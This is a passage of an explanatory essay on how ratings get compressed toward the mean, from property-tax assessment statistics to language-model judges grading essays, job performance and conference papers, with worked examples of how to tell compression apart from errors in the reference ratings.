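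The learned model still compresses values toward the mean. *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation* (2023) plots the model's values against 2021 sale prices, and the ratio of value to price clearly falls as prices rise. *Fair Property Tax* (2026) tests an option, now included in the county's public software, that penalizes this pattern during training.

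## How can compression be told apart from errors in the reference?

Luck in sale prices makes even perfect assessments look regressive, which is why the national studies tried to remove its effect. Checking an essay grader or a triage model against one person's ratings raises the same problem, so it helps to estimate how large the effect is.

Let $v$ be the logarithm of a home's true value and $u$ the luck in its sale, so that the log price is $v + u$. The assessor knows $v$ exactly. The log assessment ratio is then $v - (v + u) = -u$. Luck raises the price and lowers the ratio by the same amount, so homes that sold for more have lower ratios on average. The slope of the log ratio on the log price is

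$$-\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the luck and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance of the true log values. If log values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and luck has one of 0.1 (about 10% of the price), the slope is −0.01/0.26, or about −0.038. A home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio 2.6% lower, although the assessor has made no mistakes at all.

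The effect is small, but it grows when the homes are more alike. In a subdivision where log values have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same luck gives a slope of −0.20, and the ratio falls by 13% when the price doubles. Adding more sales only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. The error also doesn't average out across counties, because luck always tilts the line in the regressive direction.

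### The standard measures

Assessors have several statistics for this, and each handles luck differently. The simplest is the *price-related differential* (PRD), which is the average assessment ratio divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. If four homes sold for $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000 and were assessed at $120,000, $210,000, $380,000 and $680,000, their ratios are 1.20, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.85, which average 1.0125. The total assessed value is $1.39 million and the total sale price is $1.5 million, so the overall ratio is 0.927. Dividing 1.0125 by 0.927 gives a PRD of about 1.09. The overall ratio weights each home by its price, so it falls below the plain average when expensive homes have lower ratios.

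A 2026 draft revision of the International Association of Assessing Officers' advisory *Standard on Ratio Studies* says that a price-related differential (PRD) between 0.98 and 1.03 can indicate good equity. But Rakow and Bidanset warn in *Assessment Tools and Techniques to Measure and Diagnose Issues with Vertical Equity* that a few very expensive sales can distort the PRD and falsely suggest regressivity. Jensen (2009) showed in *The effects of heterogeneous variance on the detection of regressivity and progressivity* that the PRD also rises if expensive homes have more variable prices and falls if cheap homes do, whatever the assessor has done.

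Luck in the price also raises the PRD. If log values and luck both follow bell curves, an assessor who is always right gets a PRD of $e^{\sigma_u^2}$, where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of luck in the log price. The PRD is 1.01 when luck is 10% of the price and reaches the 1.03 limit when luck is about 17%.

In *The Property Tax in Focus*, Cusack and Rakow (2024) found a PRD of 1.007 for Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which contains Boston, and ratios that differed from the median by 8.1% on average. If luck caused all of that scatter, it alone would produce a PRD of about 1.010, so their PRD is not evidence of compression. Berry's data for the same county gave a PRD of 1.014 and an average scatter of 12.2%. Cusack and Rakow think he matched 2017 sales with values that were 12 to 24 months out of date. Such a mismatch adds scatter much as luck does.

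The *log-ratio slope*, which Berry and most other academic researchers used, is 1 less than the compression slope on a logarithmic scale. For the four homes it is −0.16, so the compression slope is 0.84. This is the measure that gave a misleading result in the opening example.

*Price-related bias* (PRB) is an attempt to avoid that trap by ordering homes on a mixture of price and assessed value. For a home with price $P$ and assessed value $A$, in a place where the median ratio is $m$, the stand-in for true value is

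$$\text{proxy} = \tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{A}{m}$$

(The 2026 draft prints this formula without the second half, evidently by mistake, since its text specifies equal weights.) The next step is to regress each ratio's percentage difference from the median on the base-2 logarithm of the proxy, so the result is the change in the ratio when value doubles. The four homes have proxies of 110, 205, 390 and 740 and a PRB of −0.125, so the ratio falls by about 12.5% of the median per doubling. PRB values within 0.05 of zero tend to indicate good equity.

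The mixture is meant to balance two opposite errors. If homes are sorted by price, luck in the price makes assessments look regressive. If homes are sorted by assessed value, random error in that value makes assessments look *progressive* (with higher ratios for expensive homes). Averaging price and assessed value does reduce the bias, as IAAO says. But the worked comparison below shows that the errors cancel only under conditions that a good valuation model doesn't meet.

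The *Modified Kakwani Index* (MKI) uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The MKI sorts homes by sale price, calculates how concentrated assessed value is among the expensive ones, and divides the result by the Gini coefficient of the prices. A value of 1 means that expensive homes hold the same share of assessed value as of sale value. The four homes score 0.333/0.383, or 0.87, which is regressive. Some practitioners consider 0.95 to 1.05 the best range. The index uses the whole distribution instead of fitting a line, but it still sorts by price, so luck pushes it in the regressive direction.

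### The new Vertical Equity Indicator

The 2026 draft makes a new statistic, the *Vertical Equity Indicator* (VEI), the main test of compliance. It uses the same half-and-half proxy as PRB but fits no line. The assessor sorts homes by the proxy and splits them into tenths if there are more than 500 sales, quarters if there are 51 to 500, and halves if there are 20 to 50. Then

$$\text{VEI} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{top}} - m_{\text{bottom}}}{m}$$

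where $m_{\text{top}}$ and $m_{\text{bottom}}$ are the median ratios of the highest and lowest groups. The acceptable range is −10% to 10%.

A sample with a figure outside that range fails only if there is also a gap of more than 10% between the 90% confidence intervals for the two groups' medians. In IAAO's example of 54 sales, the bottom quarter has a median ratio of 0.728 and the top quarter 1.149, for a VEI of 48.5%. The intervals run from 0.643 to 0.848 and from 1.000 to 1.248. The gap between them is 17.6% of the overall median, so the sample fails as progressive, even though its PRD of 0.993 is well inside the usual range. In a county with few sales, this rule lets quite large gaps pass because there isn't enough data to prove them.

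The first draft, in August 2025, discussed mainly the VEI. Members objected that other measures were available, and the second draft added a comparison with PRB, MKI and PRD, according to IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies Summary of Changes* (2026). IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a consensus in July that the VEI is the preferred method but that assessors can use the others. A third draft is still to come.

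The choice matters because the measures give different results for the same homes. *Fair Property Tax* compares a linear regression with a boosted-tree model of the kind Cook County uses, on about 38,000 sales that neither model was trained on. The linear model's PRB (−0.016) and MKI (0.975) are within the suggested ranges, but its PRD (1.042) and VEI (−11.6%) are not. The tree model is outside the ranges on all four measures, with a PRB of −0.091 and a VEI of −26.5%. Yet it is clearly more accurate, and explains 89% of the variation in prices, compared with 80% for the linear model.

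The VEI also doesn't measure the homes in between. For the tree model, the median ratio is 1.15 in the lowest tenth of homes and between 0.91 and 0.96 in every other tenth. Nearly all of the −26.5% comes from overvaluing the cheapest homes. The PRB fits one line through all the homes, so it would wrongly suggest that the ratio declines steadily.

### Which way should the regression run?

The argument over these statistics goes back to 1972, when Paglin and Fogarty regressed assessed value on sale price in dollars. For the four homes, the fitted line is about 49 plus 0.80 times the price. The positive intercept makes the assessments regressive because it is a larger share of a cheap home's value than of an expensive one's. Two years later Cheng ran the same regression on logarithms. On a log scale, a uniform shortfall such as Chicago's 9.4% lowers the whole line equally, so the slope no longer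 depends on severity. Subtracting 1 from Cheng's slope gives the log-ratio slope.

Kochin and Parks (1982), in *Vertical Equity in Real Estate Assessment*, reversed the regression and treated an assessment as a forecast of the sale price. They reasoned that if the assessor uses the available data efficiently, the forecast error should be unrelated to the assessment. Their test therefore regresses the log price on the log assessed value. A slope of 1 means that the assessments are fair, and a slope above 1 indicates regressivity.

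This accounts for luck. In the opening example, the log price is the log assessed value plus $u$, which is unrelated to the assessment, so the slope is exactly 1 however noisy the prices are.

But every calibrated scorer passes this test, no matter how much it compresses. An assessor who gave every home its neighborhood's average value would pass (apart from a small distortion from taking logs), yet owners of homes worth less than that average would be taxed on too high a value. Kochin and Parks's test is suited to a mortgage lender, who wants to know whether the assessed value is a good guide to the price. A homeowner wants to know whether homes truly worth $100,000 are assessed at $100,000, and testing that requires running the regression the other way.

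Clapp proposed a compromise in 1990. He gave each home a marker of 1 if its price and assessed value were both in the top third, −1 if both were in the bottom third, and 0 otherwise. He used this marker as an *instrument*, a variable that tracks true value but is supposed to be free of the errors in either measure. He predicted the log assessed value from the marker, then regressed the log price on that prediction. A slope above 1 again means regressivity.

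The marker is still affected by errors in price, since a price that is high by chance can push a home into the top third. If the logs of price and assessed value follow bell curves, the two variables enter the marker symmetrically, and Clapp's slope reduces to the standard deviation of log prices divided by that of log assessments. The slope therefore tests whether assessments are spread out as widely as prices.

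McMillen and Singh (2022), in *Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments*, argued that the regression-based measures are seriously flawed and tend to show regressivity where there is none. Their simplest demonstration, which Amornsiripanitch also used, is that the compression slope equals R-squared when an assessor's values come from a regression fitted to the same sale prices.

The algebra is right, but whether the result is a false alarm depends on why R-squared is below 1. Part of the shortfall comes from random variation in prices, which wrongs no homeowner, and part comes from gaps in the assessor's data, which do wrong homeowners. McMillen and Singh are right that the regression overstates unfairness, but attributing the whole shortfall to bias in the test would excuse every assessor who lacks information.

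They recommend comparing whole distributions instead, using Gini coefficients, the Suits index (a measure of how progressive a tax is) and a formal test of whether log prices and log assessed values have the same distribution. That last test doesn't check whether each home's assessed value matches its own price, so an assessor who randomly shuffled the correct values among the homes would pass it.

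### Three assessors in one county

A made-up county with three assessors illustrates the disagreements. As in the opening example, log values have a standard deviation of 0.5, luck has one of 0.1, and everything follows a bell curve. The first assessor reports the true value. The second, the only one who compresses, reports a best estimate based on information that explains 80% of the variation in log values. The third reports the true value plus random error with the same variance as the part that the second assessor misses (a standard deviation of about 22%).

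| Measure | Fair value or range | Exact | Best estimate | Truth plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of log ratio on true log value | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Slope of log ratio on log price | 0 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| MKI | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| VEI | −10% to 10% | −3% | −23% | +14% |
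| Kochin and Parks's slope | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Clapp's slope | 1 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.93 |

The top row gives the right answer, which no one can calculate in practice because true values are unknown. The measures that sort by price come closest to it here, but only because luck is small. If luck were 25% of the price instead of 10%, the exact assessor would have a slope of −0.20 on log price, the same as the best-estimate assessor's true slope.

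Kochin and Parks's test detects no problem with the best-estimate assessor but flags the noisy one. PRB and VEI flag the best-estimate assessor, but they also rate the noisy one as progressive, slightly outside the acceptable range. Their proxy gives the right answer when the random error in assessed values is as large as the luck in prices and neither is related to true value. Compression means that a best-estimate scorer's errors are related to true value, so they don't cancel the luck in prices.

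Random error can therefore keep PRB and VEI from detecting compression. A county whose staff make erratic manual adjustments to a compressed model's values could pass both tests, then fail them once the adjustments become less erratic. The same effect may partly explain why Cook County's linear model looks fairer than its tree model. It can't be the whole explanation, because the linear model also does better on PRD and MKI, and random error in the assessments doesn't improve scores on those measures.

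In *A review of vertical equity measures in property assessments*, Quintos, Foster, Hayes and colleagues (2023), a task force of the assessors' association, ran a similar exercise on 3,000 simulated homes with known values. They created fair, regressive and progressive assessments, and in some versions also set values 10% too low for the newest and oldest homes and 10% too high for the rest. Kochin and Parks's test consistently missed real regressivity when these age errors were present. The errors act like the noise in the table's last column, pushing the slope down while regressivity pushes it up.

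Quintos and colleagues preferred Clapp's test among those that allow for errors in prices, but they advised assessors to report several tests together. Their simulated prices had errors of only about 1.5% to 2.5%. Real sale prices are almost certainly noisier, so the study probably understates how inaccurate the price-based tests can be.

Reporting several tests is sensible, but all of them are calculated from the same two numbers for each home, a price and an assessed value. A researcher needs a third number to find out how much of the gap between those two is luck.

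### Sorting by one reference and measuring against another

Compression is easier to tell apart from errors in the reference with essay grades than with house prices. A researcher can easily pay two people to grade the same essay, but nobody can sell the same house twice on the same day.

Suppose true essay quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a human grader adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The human's grades have a variance of 125, of which 100 reflects real differences in quality. Essays that this person graded 75 therefore have an average true quality of $50 + 0.8 \times 25 = 70$. A judge that reported true quality perfectly would give them 70 on average. As in the assessor's trap, but with grades instead of prices, it would appear five points too harsh on these essays and five points too generous on essays that the person graded 25.

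A second person who grades the same essays independently and with the same accuracy also averages 70 on the essays that the first person graded 75, because the first person's lucky errors don't carry over. Measured against the second person, the perfect judge has an average error of zero on those essays. A judge with a compression slope of 0.7 would average 64, six points too low. That judge is 14 points above the mean where the second person is 20 points above it, and 14/20 gives the slope of 0.7.

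In general, if $S$ is the judge's score and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two human grades, the compression slope is

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, H_1)}{\mathrm{Cov}(H_2, H_1)}$$

The first person's errors drop out of both covariances if they are unrelated to the judge's errors and to the second person's. $H_1$ is an instrument like Clapp's marker, but a sound one, because it isn't built from the measurements being tested. Amornsiripanitch applies the same idea by using sales elsewhere in the tract.

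As a procedure, the test looks like this:

1. Have two people grade every item without seeing each other's grades.
2. Sort the items into bands by the first person's grade. In each band, average the judge's score minus the second person's grade.
3. Swap the two people's roles, repeat, and average the results.
4. As a placebo, put a third person's grades in place of the judge's and run the whole thing again.

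The third person's grades serve as a placebo and should show no compression. If they also appear to underrate the best essays and overrate the worst, something in the design is producing the pattern, and the judge's result needs to be discounted by at least that much. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit mentioned earlier, sorts essays by one human grade and measures against another.

A simpler placebo test needs only two people. It treats the second person as if they were the judge and compares their grades with the first person's. In the example, on essays the first person graded 75, the second person appears to be five points too harsh and the compressed judge appears to be 11 points too harsh. The difference is six points, the same as in the two-reference test. So a study that has already published the judge's apparent compression against one human needs only the same measurement for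 a second human to correct that figure.

When two sets of grades can't be kept separate, averaging the grades of more people helps. The perfect judge's apparent error on an essay graded 75 falls from five points with one grader to about 1.5 with the average of four, though adding graders never brings it quite to zero.

### When the two references share errors

The method depends on the two people making unrelated mistakes. If one person saw the other's grade, or if a supervisor reconciled the two, some of the false appearance of compression returns. With errors correlated at 0.5, the second person would average 72.5 on the essays that the first graded 75, and the perfect judge would look 2.5 points too harsh. Sorting essays by a final grade that combines both people's grades, and then measuring the judge against one of those grades, causes the same problem.

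Errors in the reference can also hide compression. A judge trained on the first person's grades may have learned that person's quirks, so it scores high where that person scored too high. Sorting by those grades then makes the judge look less compressed than it is.

Two people can also share a habit rather than a random error. If all the human graders avoid the ends of the scale, their grades are compressed too, and the formula gives the judge's slope relative to theirs. A judge that compresses as much as the humans do would have a slope of 1, while one that reported the truth would have a slope above 1 and appear to exaggerate. The third-person placebo can't reveal this, because the third person has the same habit.

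The problem is harder for ratings of medical urgency. Two doctors who read the same chart will both miss a blood clot that the chart doesn't mention. Their ratings may agree closely, and a model that matches them will pass the test, but all three ratings will be too low. The test then shows only whether the model compresses relative to what a doctor could tell from the chart. To measure compression relative to the patient's actual condition, at least one reference has to come from another source, such as a later scan or a diagnosis made after admission.

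### The ends of a bounded scale

Many judges choose from a few fixed grades, which is another reason ordinary error can look like a habit of avoiding extremes. Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 4 is one level too high 15% of the time, one level too low 15% of the time, and otherwise right. It can't give a 5 or a 0, so an error that would go past the end of the scale becomes a 4 or a 1.

| True level | Rated too low | Exactly right | Rated too high | Average score |
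|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 3.85 |

Every error on a level-4 case is an underrating because there is no higher level. With equal numbers of cases at each level, the compression slope is 0.91, even though the judge is not biased toward the middle. It is more accurate at the ends, where it is exactly right 85% of the time, compared with 70% at the middle levels. The underrating at level 4 still matters if level 4 means an emergency, but retraining the judge to give more extreme ratings would be the wrong remedy. A finer scale would help more, since the same error rates on a ten-level scale give a slope of 0.98.

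The direction of the errors at the top is therefore no evidence about the judge. It is more useful to compare how often the judge underrates 4s with how often it underrates 3s. A judge that really avoids the top grade would underrate 4s more often, but in the table both rates are 15%.

The two-person placebo also accounts for the edge of the scale, because human grades stop there too. If two people and the judge all have the error rates in the table, the essays that the first person gave the top grade of 4 average 3.72 from both the second person and the judge. Both therefore seem to mark the best essays down by more than a quarter of a level compared with the first person.

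The edge of the scale can also explain only a limited shortfall. If a judge is equally likely to err upward or downward, it must give the top grade to at least half of the cases that deserve it, because correct ratings and upward errors both end up there. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 matched the human grade in well under half of the cases at each end of the scale. Errors in the human grades could account for some of the shortfall, and a second, independent set of grades for the same drawings would show how much.

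## Do language-model judges compress ratings of quality?

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-grading audit cited earlier, is by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher who released it in August 2026. It covers 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, and 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each judge graded every essay three times, except for one model that did not grade the English essays because its provider withdrew access partway through. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses before collecting any data. Those hypotheses did not cover compression or calibration, so the analyses of both are exploratory.

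The Portuguese essays are practice answers for the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. Students had sent them to public websites, where evaluators scored them from 0 to 1,000. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it.

Some of that is overall severity, since the 12 judges averaged 88 points below the human scores across all the essays. After adjusting for this, they scored the weakest essays about 150 points too high and the strongest about 128 points too low.

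Errors in the human scores probably account for much of the rest. Each Brazilian essay has only one human score, so Sunkavalli had to use it both to sort the essays and to measure the judges' errors. Errors in that score therefore exaggerate the compression, as luck in sale prices does, so Sunkavalli treats the Brazilian figures as upper bounds.

Those bounds could be quite loose. The audit's other statistics imply that the judges' scores rose by about 0.39 points for each point of human score. On the English essays, the correlation between two trained graders' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set. If the Brazilian scores are about as reliable, say 0.7, then even a perfect judge's scores would rise by only 0.7 points for each point of human score, and would show about half of the observed difference between the weakest and strongest fifths. Corrected for this unreliability,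 the judges' slope would be 0.39/0.7, or about 0.56. The websites' evaluators may well be less reliable than trained graders, and the real compression would then be even smaller.

### The test with two graders

Two trained people independently graded each of the English essays, which come from a 2012 competition, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one grade and compare the judges' ratings with the other. All 11 judges compressed their ratings on two of the four essay sets. Compression was absent on a third set, and on the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays.

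| Essay set | Judges' average severity (share of scale) | Change in judges' error from weak to strong essays (share of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 31% too low | −27% |
| Set 1 | 24% too low | −14% |
| Set 2 | 14% too low | about none |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | 8% too low | +8% |

The audit also includes a placebo slope for the human graders, which ran in the opposite direction on the two sets with compression. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the placebo seems to put the first grader in the judge's place. That slope would be positive for any pair of imperfect graders, since the first grader's chance errors help decide which band an essay falls into.

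The four sets fall in the same order on severity as on compression, though Sunkavalli doesn't remark on it. The bottom of the scale may be the reason. A judge that marks most essays down by 30% of the scale can't take that much off an essay that deserves a mark near the bottom, so the weakest essays avoid most of the penalty. If so, some of the compression on sets 1 and 7 is a side effect of severity. Four sets are too few to be confident, and the differences in compression could instead reflect how good the judges' information was on each set. On set 8, the best judge correlated with a human grader at 0.69, better than the other human did (0.62).

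### What calibration recovered

Sunkavalli also tried to correct the Brazilian scores, fitting each correction on 100 human-graded essays per judge and testing it on 400 others. The simplest correction adds a constant. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the scale. Equipercentile mapping matches the two distributions, so that an essay at the judge's 90th percentile gets the score at the human 90th percentile. The errors in the table are averages for the whole panel. The last two columns are for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges, with a pass mark of 600. The compression slopes are estimates from the audit's published statistics, measured against the single human score.

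| Correction | Typical error (points) | Compression slope (approximate) | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 0.39 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant added | 160 | 0.39 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 0.27 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 0.52 | 14% | 14% |

Adding a constant produced most of the improvement, and only ten human-graded essays were needed to reduce the error to 167. But calibration still left a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted. The constant also has to be measured again whenever the model changes, because scores can shift between versions. Scores for the same essays fell by 133 points between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

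Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile mapping to overfitting. It looks more like the ordinary price of undoing compression. The judges' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.515 on average, and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. The best-fitting straight line would then leave a typical error of

$$180\sqrt{1 - 0.515^2} \approx 154$$

which is the figure for linear equating. Spreading the scores as widely as the human ones would leave

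$$180\sqrt{2(1 - 0.515)} \approx 177$$

which is almost exactly the figure for equipercentile mapping, without any overfitting. The most accurate correction gets there by pulling scores about a third closer to the average than the judges had put them. Anyone who picked a correction by its error would choose the one that compresses most.

Applying a pass mark caused even more harm on the first set of English essays, where Sunkavalli used the second human grader's mark as the standard. Uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, compared with 4% for the first human grader.

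### Too little information, or too few numbers?

The remedy for compressed ratings depends on their cause. A judge that can't distinguish the best essays from the merely good ones needs better information, but one that can distinguish them and still gives nearly everything a 3 or a 4 needs a different scale or prompt.

A calibrated scorer's scores spread less widely than the true values, by a factor equal to the correlation between the two. A judge whose scores spread even less than that is compressing more than its information justifies. Errors in the human grades change the relative spread and the correlation by the same factor, so the comparison still holds when human grades are used in place of the true values. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' scores spread about 0.76 times as widely as the human ones, but their correlation with the human scores was about 0.52. On average, the judges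 used more of the scale than a calibrated scorer with the same correlation would.

The same holds in a second study, although its main finding is severe compression. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, on a scale from 1 to 6. All 18 compressed the scale. Essays that humans graded 6, of which there were only ten, averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays that humans graded 1 averaged 2.15. Grades of 2, 3 and 4 made up 97% of the models' grades and 85% of the human grades.

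Each essay had only one human grade, so the gaps are overstated here too. Given how well human graders of these essays agree with each other, a perfect judge would average about 5.2 on essays graded 6 and 1.5 on those graded 1, which accounts for roughly 40% of the gap at each end. The typical model's grades spread 0.62 times as widely as the human grades and correlated with them at about 0.53. Again there is no sign of extra compression, though random scatter in a model's grades could be hiding some.

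Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits these judges, but their own corrections suggest that information matters more than calibration. They used 100 human-graded essays to redraw the boundaries between the best single model's grades. The model then gave a 5 or 6 to 53% of the essays that humans had graded that high, up from 9%. But errors of two or more points rose from 6.6% of essays to 19.6%, and overall agreement with the human grades fell slightly. When the researchers instead averaged the three best models and added essay length, the combined score identified 71% of the best essays and made large errors on only 3.2% of essays.

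The human grades correlated with essay length at 0.73 and the models' grades at only 0.42, which is odd because the length of an essay is evident from its text. As a result, the typical model graded the shortest fifth of essays half a point higher than the human graders did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. It is debatable whether the models are wrong. If human graders reward length for its own sake, some of the essays that appear underrated are merely long, and comparison with a second human grader who has the same bias wouldn't expose the problem. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature when the grade has serious consequences.

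Other essay collections show the same pattern. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compares ratings by Google's Gemma with the single official band given to each of 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Gemma rated 42.3% of the low-band essays higher than their official band and 27.0% of the high-band essays as medium.

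Most of these judges are much less capable than the best current models. Rangel and Davalos also tried four Anthropic models on 50 of their essays, and the best of the four, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with the human grades about as well as human graders agree with each other. Those 50 essays include too few 5s and 6s to show whether the model compresses its ratings.

### The same information on two scales

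Research on job performance best separates compression caused by habit from compression caused by missing information. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate people in three settings, each with a clearer standard than the last.

They started with the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, for whom no objective standard exists. On an ordinary five-point scale, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", the model gave about 60% of them the midpoint and almost never used the bottom two grades. Company managers rate their staff in much the same way. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. It gave a 1 to only 0.2% of them, or one chief executive. Rating them in groups of five raised that only to 0.8%.

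Missing information can explain why a rater who knows little about a chief executive would choose the middle, but not why the ratings lean upward, because a best estimate would be too high as often as too low. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that the upward lean comes from the politeness of the texts the model was trained on.

In the second setting, the model rated job applications that another copy of it had been told to write at five levels of quality. It was still lenient on the ordinary scale, mostly giving applications from the bottom fifth a 2 or a 3. When it rated five applications at a time, with instructions to grade by fifths, it put close to 20% in each grade.

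The third setting used data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out hard-to-read text, ten pages of ten images each. The rater saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5% correct) and the standard deviation. On the ordinary scale, GPT-5-mini gave the middle grade to 56.5% of workers. The clustering disappeared on the scale of fifths. The model had the same information about each worker on both scales, so a lack of information can't account for the difference. Rilke and Sliwka's explanation is that the model had not been given the number of correct answers that "meets expectations" requires, and that it defaulted to the middle grade when uncertain.

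This means that many middling grades are weak evidence about what a judge can detect. It doesn't make the 56.5% an error, since there is no correct share of workers who meet expectations.

Rilke and Sliwka then asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that would match the worker's percentage of correct answers over all ten pages. There was now a right answer and a best possible guess, which they estimated by regressing workers' true results on the single page. The model's ratings followed that guess almost perfectly, rising by 0.525 points for each percentage point on the page. They were also closer to the truth than the ratings of human supervisors with the same information, by about 9 points on average when no bonus depended on the rating and by about 13 when one did. Supervisors added almost 10 points when they knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus, while the model did not raise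 its ratings.

These nearly ideal ratings are heavily compressed. A worker whose true accuracy is 80% will average 80% on a random page, and so receive an average rating of $20.2 + 0.525 \times 80 = 62$. A supervisor who wanted to reward the best workers in proportion to their output would find that unfair, and could fix it only by looking at more pages. On the scale of fifths, by contrast, the model seems to have ranked workers by the page it saw, without allowing for luck. A best-estimate rater would have put fewer than a fifth of them in each end group. Given the same facts, the model clustered its ratings in the middle, shrank them by the right amount or didn't shrink them at all, depending on the question.

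Another way to separate the two causes is to give a second scorer the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues did this with the clock drawings, and image models trained for the task had steeper slopes than all three language models. The drawings evidently contained enough information for a scorer to compress its ratings less. But the difference between GPT-5 and one of the trained models was only 0.049, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.096, and training had also given that model a chance to learn how these particular clinicians use the scale.

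### Favorite numbers

Some judges favor the same few grades whatever they are grading. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 out of 5 to more than half of the replies it graded, while GPT-4o favored 4. These preferences mostly persisted when the researchers listed the grades in a different order or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, which suggests that the judges favor a position on the scale rather than a particular symbol. Including a graded sample answer in the prompt had more influence. When the sample's grade was between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give similar grades. A sample graded 5 didn't have this effect, and it led to some of the most accurate grades.

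Language-model judges often favor a score away from the middle of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open-weight models used the whole scale.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, may be one reason judges compress their ratings. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models before and after alignment, asking each to grade translations from 0 to 9. The aligned versions gave grades clustered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the human grades were distributed differently for each pair. The grades were more varied before alignment.

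The study measures kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few values far from it. Moving every grade halfway to the average leaves kurtosis unchanged, so the statistic can't detect compression toward the average, and the study doesn't prove that alignment causes it. The result is also less uniform than the summary suggests. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction, but in only 15 of 28 on translation.

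The aligned models were also usually better judges. Their grades correlated more closely with human grades in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, and all four exceptions involved the same model, Gemma. Sato and colleagues suggest that some of the variety in the unaligned models' grades came from random answers, because those models followed the instructions poorly. Random answers widen the spread of grades without adding information about quality. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 42 judges grading text in Indian languages and found that training widened the spread of their scores without bringing them closer to human scores.

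Sato and colleagues found that changing the range of the scale helped more than adjusting the output afterward, but the best range differed by model and task. For Gemma's grades of English-to-German translations, a scale of 1 to 100 raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, which is still too weak to be of much use.

A preference for certain numbers doesn't explain all clustering either. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to estimate each model's underlying preference for each number and subtract it. On one task with a top score of 4, where higher true scores were more common, nearly all the judges gave most items a 3. Yet the models had little underlying preference for 3, so the correction made 3s even more likely. The researchers attribute the clustering to the models' limited ability, which would mean it came from missing information rather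 than a habit of choosing 3.

### Peer review

Peer review at scientific conferences is a good place to test for compression because several people review each paper. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They sorted the papers by one human reviewer's rating, as a measure of quality, and compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of the other human reviewers. The other reviewers' ratings rose with the quality of the paper, while GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 out of 10.

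This comes closest to a two-reference test in automated peer review, and it found nearly total compression. The human ratings weren't fully independent, because reviewers can see each other's ratings and revise their own, although 75% to 81% of reviews don't change. Errors shared among reviewers could make the line for human ratings too steep, but they couldn't cause the flatness of GPT-4o's line.

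The study leaves the cause open. GPT-4o may have been unable to judge the papers, or it may have distinguished between them but kept its ratings within a single point. Though lenient in its ratings, it was stricter than the conference when the researchers gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked whether to accept each one. It accepted 19%, all of which the conference had also accepted, while the conference accepted 46.5%.

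Reviewers who write with a language model's help show a weaker version of the pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that these reviewers rated the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did and the strongest papers about the same.

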